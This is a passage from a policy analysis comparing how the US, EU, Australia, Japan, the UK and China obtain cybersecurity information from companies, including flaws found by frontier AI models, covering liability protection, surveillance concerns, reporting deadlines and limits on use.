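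Industries used to choose their own representatives, but under the new arrangement the director of CISA approves every member and can remove them. FDD thinks this could help CISA bring people together faster in a crisis, but wants it to publish the criteria and let sectors nominate members. Law enforcement and intelligence officials will also take part, according to the DHS notice quoted by CyberScoop, so a company that trusts CISA may still speak less freely if the FBI is present.

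Existing laws could fill some of the gap. The 2015 Act should cover a company's description of an attacker's method at a meeting, and the 2002 law can cover a utility's account of its essential systems. Neither clearly covers a frank discussion about which industry is least prepared and why, the kind of conversation CIPAC's members valued.

### Personal data and surveillance

Civil liberties groups worry that companies sharing information to stop an attack may also hand over details about their customers. Those details can then reach intelligence agencies and prosecutors.

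Guariglia told Congress that AI makes any such collection more revealing. Officials once needed many hours to follow one person, which limited how many people they could watch. An AI model could now infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from visits to its website, reactions to its social media posts and the location of the person's phone during services. He was speaking about surveillance in general rather than the 2015 Act, but the same reasoning applies to logs that companies share after an attack, because an internet address that means little on its own can identify a person when officials combine it with other records.

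His proposed remedies go well beyond cyber defence. He wants Congress to pass a bill that would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024 by 219 to 199. He also wants to reform Section 702, a surveillance law under which the NSA obtains digital communications from private companies. The FBI has searched these communications without a warrant for information about Americans.

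Officials answer that they sometimes need personal details. They can't warn a victim whose name a company has removed, and a criminal's email address may be the best clue to the next attack. Congress could protect customers better than the 2015 Act does without hiding victims from officials. For instance, it could require officials to get a warrant before searching the shared data for a particular American, and to record each search so that an inspector can check it.

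### Customers' right to sue

Liability protection also makes it harder for customers to sue. The EFF opposed the Act partly because of its "broad immunity clauses" (*EFF Disappointed as CISA Passes Senate*, 2015). Suppose an email provider shares a customer's private messages with the government because its software wrongly flags them as part of an attack. A court would have to dismiss the customer's claim unless the provider had broken the Act's rules. The customer would have trouble proving that, and may never learn that the provider shared anything.

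The business groups that want a long renewal of the Act argue fairly that a company should not face years of litigation for sending a useful warning in good faith. But protecting companies does not justify leaving customers without a remedy. Congress could let people who are harmed claim compensation from the government instead, since the government asked for the information and the public benefits from it. It could also require companies to tell customers about mistaken disclosures once the danger has passed.

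### Telling the government before the public

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods.

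The obvious first person to tell about a flaw in a program is usually its maker, who can fix it. But a weakness in a widely used algorithm may affect thousands of products, and no single company can repair them all. Governments can at least warn the operators of the most sensitive systems. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards, and both plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027.

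The public could act on the announcement even though it left out the method, which attackers could have used. A company can move to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. The two companies also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Secrecy still caused problems. People who rely on the older algorithms could not tell whether their own systems were affected, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. These users got some reassurance only later, when the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026).

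Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, provided a partial check on the companies' account. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This onward sharing also helped the public, because a second government could vouch for a claim that outsiders could not test.

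The case raises the same question as the clearinghouse, because the NSA has an interest in both repairing these weaknesses and using them. There appears to be no public information on whether the companies limited what US agencies may do with the methods. Two developers separately found weaknesses, which lends some support to Guariglia's argument about rediscovery, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

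### What the public needs to know

Many of the arrangements between companies and the US government are hard for outsiders to examine. Some attendees of the April meeting said officials had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The rules for testing models before release are unpublished, and ANCHOR-CI can meet in private. The EFF warns that combining government secrecy with trade secrecy is especially risky, because neither the people affected nor independent auditors can find out about mistakes or abuse.

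The EFF and the AI companies agree on some things. Guariglia, for example, opposes making developers ask the government for permission to release a model. But he also objects to "overbroad protections for vendors' commercial information", which he says make it harder for Congress to supervise the government, so the EFF may oppose developers who want officials to keep more of their information confidential.

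The public has reasons to care about the terms of sharing as well as the results. Officials who depend on a company's help may be reluctant to regulate it. A company that gives them early access to a model may gain influence over rules that affect its competitors. And if officials keep a flaw secret, the people whose computers contain it bear the risk without any say in the decision.

Agencies could publish their standard agreements, what kinds of information they request, which offices may see it and how long they keep it. They could also publish yearly counts of the flaws reported to them and the flaws they disclosed, along with how long they kept the rest. They could do this without publishing an exploit or a list of a power company's systems. Congressional committees could see the confidential terms and individual cases. The House members who wrote in May made a similar but smaller request,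 for a way to brief Congress promptly when new AI capabilities affect national security or critical infrastructure.

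## How do other governments ask, and what do they promise in return?

The European Union requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it. Australia makes most reporting voluntary and promises companies that it won't use the information they volunteer in regulatory enforcement against them. Japan and the United Kingdom responded to Mythos Preview with requests, and are separately introducing legal duties planned before the model appeared. None of these duties is aimed at flaws that an AI model has found but nobody has exploited, although such flaws accumulated in 2026.

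The first two rows of the table are direct responses to frontier AI. The others are general rules that would exist without it.

| Arrangement | Who is asked | Kind of information | By when | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK call for AI partners (voluntary) | AI developers and security firms | Access to models, test results, engineering help | No legal deadline | Left to individual agreements |
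| Japan's financial working group (voluntary) | Banks, the stock exchange, IT suppliers | Views on threats and defences | No legal deadline | No special legal protection |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (compulsory) | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Exploited flaws, severe incidents | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Reporting alone does not increase liability, but regulators can receive the information |
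| Australia's limited use rules (voluntary) | Organisations affected by an incident | Signs of attack, logs, defences and flaws connected with the incident | No deadline | No regulatory enforcement against the company, and little use in court |
| Japan's 2025 cyber defence law (compulsory) | Infrastructure operators, telecommunications companies | Essential systems, incidents, traffic data | In stages to November 2027 | Mainly for preventing attacks, with independent oversight of traffic collection |
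| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (compulsory once law) | Essential services, data centres, managed service providers and others | Significant incidents | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Regulators can use the reports and share them for listed purposes |

### European Union: 24 hours to report an exploited flaw

The 2024 Cyber Resilience Act applies to products sold in the EU, wherever their makers are based. Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and most of its rules take effect on 11 December 2027 (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*).

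A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

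The reporting deadline runs from when the maker learns of the exploitation, even if it learns from a customer's complaint or a news report, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out in *CRA reporting obligations*. The duty also covers products that the maker no longer supports. But the firm adds that makers do not have to search their old products for flaws or report what they knew before the duty began.

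The Act counts a flaw as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Anthropic's discovery of the OpenBSD flaw would therefore not have required a report, because the company was testing in good faith. The thousands of other flaws in its backlog would not require one either, unless an attacker used them. Makers may report such flaws voluntarily.

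Open-source projects get lighter treatment. The Act creates a category of "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support open-source software without selling it. Stewards have to report only to the extent that they take part in developing a product, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page indicates that their duty to report starts later than the manufacturers'.

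#### Who receives the report, and who can delay it

The maker files one report through a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the incident response team of one EU country, normally the country where the maker has its main base. That team must then pass it without delay to the teams of every other EU country where the product is on sale. A report on a popular program could therefore reach teams in all 27 countries.

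In exceptional circumstances, the first team may delay passing on the report, but only for as long as cybersecurity reasons strictly require. The maker can ask for a delay, and a coordinated disclosure already under way is one accepted reason. The team must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it expects to pass the report on.

In even rarer cases, ENISA itself at first receives only an outline, with the name of the product and the general nature of the exploit. The maker must have indicated one of three things:

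- as far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the first team's country;
- spreading the details would harm that country's essential interests;
- spreading them would itself create an imminent and high security risk.

These exceptions delay only the wider sharing of a report. However sensitive the flaw, one government's team receives the maker's report within days, often before a patch exists.

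#### The security researchers' objection

More than 50 security specialists opposed the duty in an open letter in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the text. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of products with unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals or hostile states could steal. They wanted makers to report only after a fix was available, and wanted the law to bar agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attack. They also wanted to exempt flaws that researchers had exploited only in good-faith tests.

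The final Act exempts good-faith research and allows the delays described above, but it omits the ban on intelligence use. Katie Moussouris raised the same objection to the US clearinghouse, which, unlike the Act, is voluntary for companies.

Two features of the Act reduce the danger. The list should be short, since it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The 72-hour notification requires general information about the flaw and the exploit rather than working code. AI weakens the second safeguard, because an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview may need little more than the product's name and the type of flaw to work out the rest.

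There is also a good case for early reports. If attackers are already inside hospitals in one country, hospitals elsewhere can watch for them or disconnect the product before a patch exists. Under the researchers' preferred rule, officials would not have been told until there was a patch. Much therefore depends on how well ENISA and the national teams protect the platform, and its preparation did not inspire confidence. It was still not running in late June, less than three months before companies had to use it, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026).

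#### What the EU promises in return

The EU promises companies little in return for reporting. Reporting a flaw does not by itself increase a company's liability, but a customer can still sue over the flaw. The national teams must also give market regulators whatever they need to enforce the Act, so a company that reports an exploited flaw may be handing evidence of poor security to the officials who can fine it. The 2015 Act in the United States largely protects companies from this. The EU can promise less because it doesn't need companies to agree to report. The risk is that some makers will be slow to conclude that they have "reliable evidence" of exploitation.

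### Australia: a limit on use, but no immunity

Australia's parliament adopted two limited use rules in November 2024. One covers the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also helps organisations respond to cyberattacks. The other covers the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major incidents.

The ASD rule protects information that an organisation volunteers and anything the agency "acquired or prepared" with the organisation's consent, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Limited use obligation is now law* (2024). The second protection matters because, if a hospital lets ASD staff examine its servers, their notes will probably describe its mistakes more frankly than its own report would.

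Officials may use the information to help the victim, warn others and coordinate the response. They may not use it or pass it on to investigate or punish the organisation for breaking a civil or regulatory law, but this ban does not cover criminal offences. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator*, the limits on the Coordinator also apply to recording the information.

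Courts generally cannot admit the information as evidence either, even in criminal cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD’s legal role in responding to cyber security incidents* (2024) lists exceptions, including prosecutions for giving officials false information or obstructing them, cases about breaches of the limited use rule itself, coroners' inquiries and royal commissions.

None of this gives a company immunity. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) says the rule is "not intended to be a 'safe harbour'" and does not stop regulators or police from seeking information about an incident directly. If a clinic tells the agency that intruders copied patient records because the clinic had ignored a warning for months, the privacy regulator cannot get that account from the agency to build a case. The regulator can still open its own investigation and ask the clinic what happened,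 and the patients can still sue.

Limited use therefore restricts only the copy of the facts that a company shares, and anyone with the power to demand the same facts can still do so. This gives some confidence to companies that have done nothing wrong, without letting careless ones escape the consequences. Australia already has the rule that Congress could adopt for US regulators, but Australian companies get no equivalent of the US protection from lawsuits over the act of sharing.

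Australia applies similar limits to reports that are compulsory rather than voluntary. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, businesses above a certain size that pay a ransom to cyber criminals must tell the government within 72 hours. The Act restricts the use of these reports to permitted purposes, preserves legal privilege and limits their use as evidence against the business (Australian Government, 2024).

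An AI developer would be concerned that the rules centre on incidents and the organisations they affect, so they fit a hospital's account of an attack much better than a developer's test results for an unreleased model. It would also be concerned that ASD, like the NSA, both defends networks and gathers foreign intelligence. According to its published principles, ASD normally discloses the flaws it finds but may keep one secret when this serves the national interest. The limited use rules deal with regulators and courts, and do not specify what an intelligence agency may do with a flaw.

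### Japan: a task force for banks and a duty for infrastructure

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the heads of the three largest banks on 24 April 2026, the day after the White House emailed its questions to US companies. The central bank's governor, the National Cybersecurity Office and the Tokyo Stock Exchange also took part. Katayama called AI-related attacks "a threat that is already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). Reuters reported in *Japan launches financial task force amid AI security fears* (2026) that the participants agreed to set up a task force because of concern about Mythos Preview.

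A working group followed in May, bringing together banks, the companies that run their IT, and officials to form a common understanding of the threat and work out responses (*Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”*, Financial Services Agency, 2026). On 22 May the Financial Services Agency sent financial businesses its *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026), which mainly asked them to act against frontier AI threats rather than to hand over information.

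The Japanese approach avoided some of ONCD's difficulties by dealing with one industry and bringing the people who run bank systems together with their suppliers. A bank that was asked about an old payment program could consult the company that maintains it. But the Financial Services Agency also supervises the banks, so its requests are hard to refuse, and it does not appear to have promised that its inspectors will ignore what banks say in the group.

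#### The 2025 active cyber defence law

Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defence law in May 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview. The law lets the police and the armed forces themselves access and disable computers that attackers are using, whereas the US hacking programme works through private companies. It also places duties on two groups of companies.

Operators of designated infrastructure, in sectors such as power, finance and railways, must register certain important computer systems with the government, including details of the products they use. They must also report intrusions and some signs that one may be coming. An operator that ignores an official order to comply can be fined. The law, published on 23 May 2025, required these duties to take effect within 18 months, by late November 2026.

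ONCD asked companies which systems they cannot operate without, and Japan's register makes a similar disclosure compulsory. If a flaw appears in one brand of controller, Japanese officials can look up who uses it and warn those operators directly. Attackers could also use the register as a list of targets, a risk that worried US companies. Japan imposes a confidentiality duty, backed by criminal penalties, on the officials and companies that handle such information. This can deter an official from leaking it but does nothing to stop a foreign intruder.

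Telecommunications companies face a different demand, because the government will be able to look for attacks by copying traffic that enters, leaves or passes through Japan. It needs approval from an independent commission to do this without the consent of the people communicating. Software must filter the traffic so that officials analyse only technical data, such as internet addresses and commands, and not the content of messages. The law does not cover traffic that stays within Japan. This part of the law may take effect as late as November 2027.

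Few companies in the other three countries face anything comparable under these arrangements. Traffic records fall under the third of the five kinds of information, customer data and logs, and customers have no say in whether they are collected. The filter and the commission are meant to make up for that, but outsiders will have to rely on the commission to learn whether the filter works.

### United Kingdom: many requests and an unfinished law

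On 15 April, within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, British ministers told business leaders across the economy that AI models could now do work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). Six days later, the telecommunications regulator wrote to operators of essential services and urged "continued and proactive investment in cyber defence" (Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). The FCA, the financial conduct regulator, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in a similar warning to financial firms.

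These letters asked companies to protect themselves. On 22 April the security minister, Dan Jarvis, went further and asked AI developers to "co-develop AI for national cyber defence", because the government could not protect its most critical networks with off-the-shelf products (Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). The resulting systems would find and repair flaws on their own. In return he offered classified intelligence about threats, which companies cannot get elsewhere.

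Jarvis set no deadline and did not say who would own the results, how the government would protect a developer's secrets or whether it would pay. He promised that a formal agenda would follow. In July the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, sought AI partners for a national "Cyber Shield", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. In October the Treasury set aside £130 million for AI cyber defence. A minister announcing the funding said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). Most leading AI developers are American, so the government may be asking these companies to help reduce its dependence on them.

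The UK Government asked less of other businesses. Companies that sign its voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge agree to make security a responsibility of the board, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require suppliers to hold a basic security certificate. To join Early Warning, a company gives the agency its internet addresses and domain names, which reveal little, and the agency alerts it when it sees signs of trouble there. Ministers wrote to more than 180 large companies about the pledge in April and were inviting businesses to sign in September, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026).

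The government can also examine models through its AI Security Institute before forming a view of them. The institute tested Mythos Preview in April, and by October it was evaluating the latest generation after working with leading developers and the US government. The same Cabinet Office announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), reports that two pilots with frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems. Governments rarely publish such results, although the figure does not separate serious flaws from trivial ones.

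#### What the bill would require

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a general law, in November 2025. It was not in force in late November 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

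The bill extends existing security rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and designated critical suppliers. A regulated company would have to notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The UK Government's *Incident reporting* factsheet explains that the first notice can be brief, with a fuller report after 72 hours. An intrusion could be reportable even if it had not yet disrupted a service. Data centres and digital and managed service providers would then have to identify and tell the customers the incident had probably harmed.

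The bill's terms for using reported information are closer to the EU's Act than to Australia's rules, because the regulator that receives a report also enforces the law. Clause 18 would let regulators share information with other authorities for listed purposes, according to the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). In June MPs voted on an amendment that would have stopped some sharing with overseas authorities for criminal prosecutions, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In October the government proposed limiting international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

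The bill contained little about AI when the government introduced it. In February the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether a new kind of failure involving machine learning had played a part, even if the damage was prevented (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In July members of the Lords complained of an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026). In October the government put forward an amendment to help it understand AI-related security incidents and prevent their recurrence. It also said it would look at how companies could report near misses. The details depend on later regulations and consultation, so AI developers do not yet know what they would have to report.

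In November, a Lords committee still thought the bill fell short of the standards the country needs (Martin 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The same month, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). If that forecast is right, regulations that require another round of consultation could come too late.

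### Do duties work better than requests?

The duties are much clearer than the requests. A manufacturer subject to the Cyber Resilience Act knows what to report, to whom and by when, whereas some of the companies that received ONCD's questions did not understand them. A duty also applies to companies that would never volunteer, and it places the same burden on competitors.

To make a legal duty that clear, legislators have to define in advance what triggers it. The EU chose exploitation and the UK chose significant incidents, both of which happen after an attacker has acted. Requests can cover earlier stages, such as a model that nobody has released or a flaw that nobody has used. No government has written a rule requiring a developer to report every serious flaw its model finds in other companies' products. Such a rule might mainly produce more reports that nobody has time to read, given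 the existing backlog of unrepaired flaws.

There is no good evidence yet on which approach produces more useful information. The EU's duty is three months old, Japan's is newer, and Britain has no such duty. Australia's rules have operated for two years, but whether a company calls the agency depends on many things besides the law.

### One flaw, several governments

Suppose a Dublin software company sells a tool for managing computers remotely, and also runs it as a service for British clients. It has customers in the United States, Australia and Japan. At nine on a Monday morning, it learns that attackers have used an unknown flaw in the tool to break into a client's network. Assume the British bill has become law and the incident is serious enough to require reporting.

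| Government | What the company has to do | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Report to the Irish response team and ENISA | Tuesday, 9 am |
| UK | Notify the Information Commissioner and the NCSC, and later its affected customers | Tuesday, 9 am |
| US | Nothing under the 2015 Act, but it should tell CISA first if it wants liability protection | None |
| Australia | Nothing under the limited use rules, though its customers may have duties of their own | None |
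| Japan | Nothing directly, but infrastructure operators that use the tool may have to report an intrusion | None |

The same few engineers who know how the flaw works have to write the patch and supply facts for all these reports. In *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, Flack (2026), a security consultant, advises companies that face overlapping British and European rules to treat them as a single board-level discussion about resilience. That helps with planning, but companies still have to deal with different forms, definitions and thresholds.

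Speed can also conflict with secrecy. The company would like to tell as few people as possible until its patch is ready, but both the EU and the UK would make it inform affected customers, any of whom could leak the news. It can ask the Irish team to delay passing on the report, but that request doesn't apply to the British regulator. If the regulator shares the details with a partner abroad in the meantime, the delay will do less to keep them secret.

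One government's promise to limit how it uses a company's report does not bind other governments. The 2015 Act would keep a US regulator from using the company's report to CISA for most enforcement, and the Australian rules would do much the same in Australia. Neither binds a European market regulator that receives the same facts through ENISA's platform. A careful lawyer will therefore write every version as if the least protective recipient will read it. As a result, the governments that offer the strongest protection may get reports no more candid than the others do.

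The company may sometimes be unable to meet all its obligations. If it had learned of the attack in a classified US briefing, American law could forbid it from sharing what it heard, while the EU's 24-hour reporting period might already have started. Non-disclosure agreements like those officials reportedly asked companies to sign in April could create a milder conflict. The company would have to ask the US officials to release a version it could report, or find independent evidence of the attack.

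China's rules create a sharper conflict. Since 2021, China has required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The rules also forbid anyone who discovers a flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found this flaw could tell the Dublin company but not ENISA. If the company is subject to the Chinese rules, it would have to give the ministry details of a flaw that Western governments might be trying to keep from Chinese intelligence.

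Governments can reduce these problems by sharing with one another, so that a company doesn't have to brief each one separately. The United States, for example, briefed Britain on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found. No one is known to have exploited them, so the EU's duty would not have applied even if the companies made the affected products. The US government could therefore choose which allies to tell. A company that relies on such sharing saves time but loses control over who knows about the flaw, unless its agreement with the first government limits further sharing.
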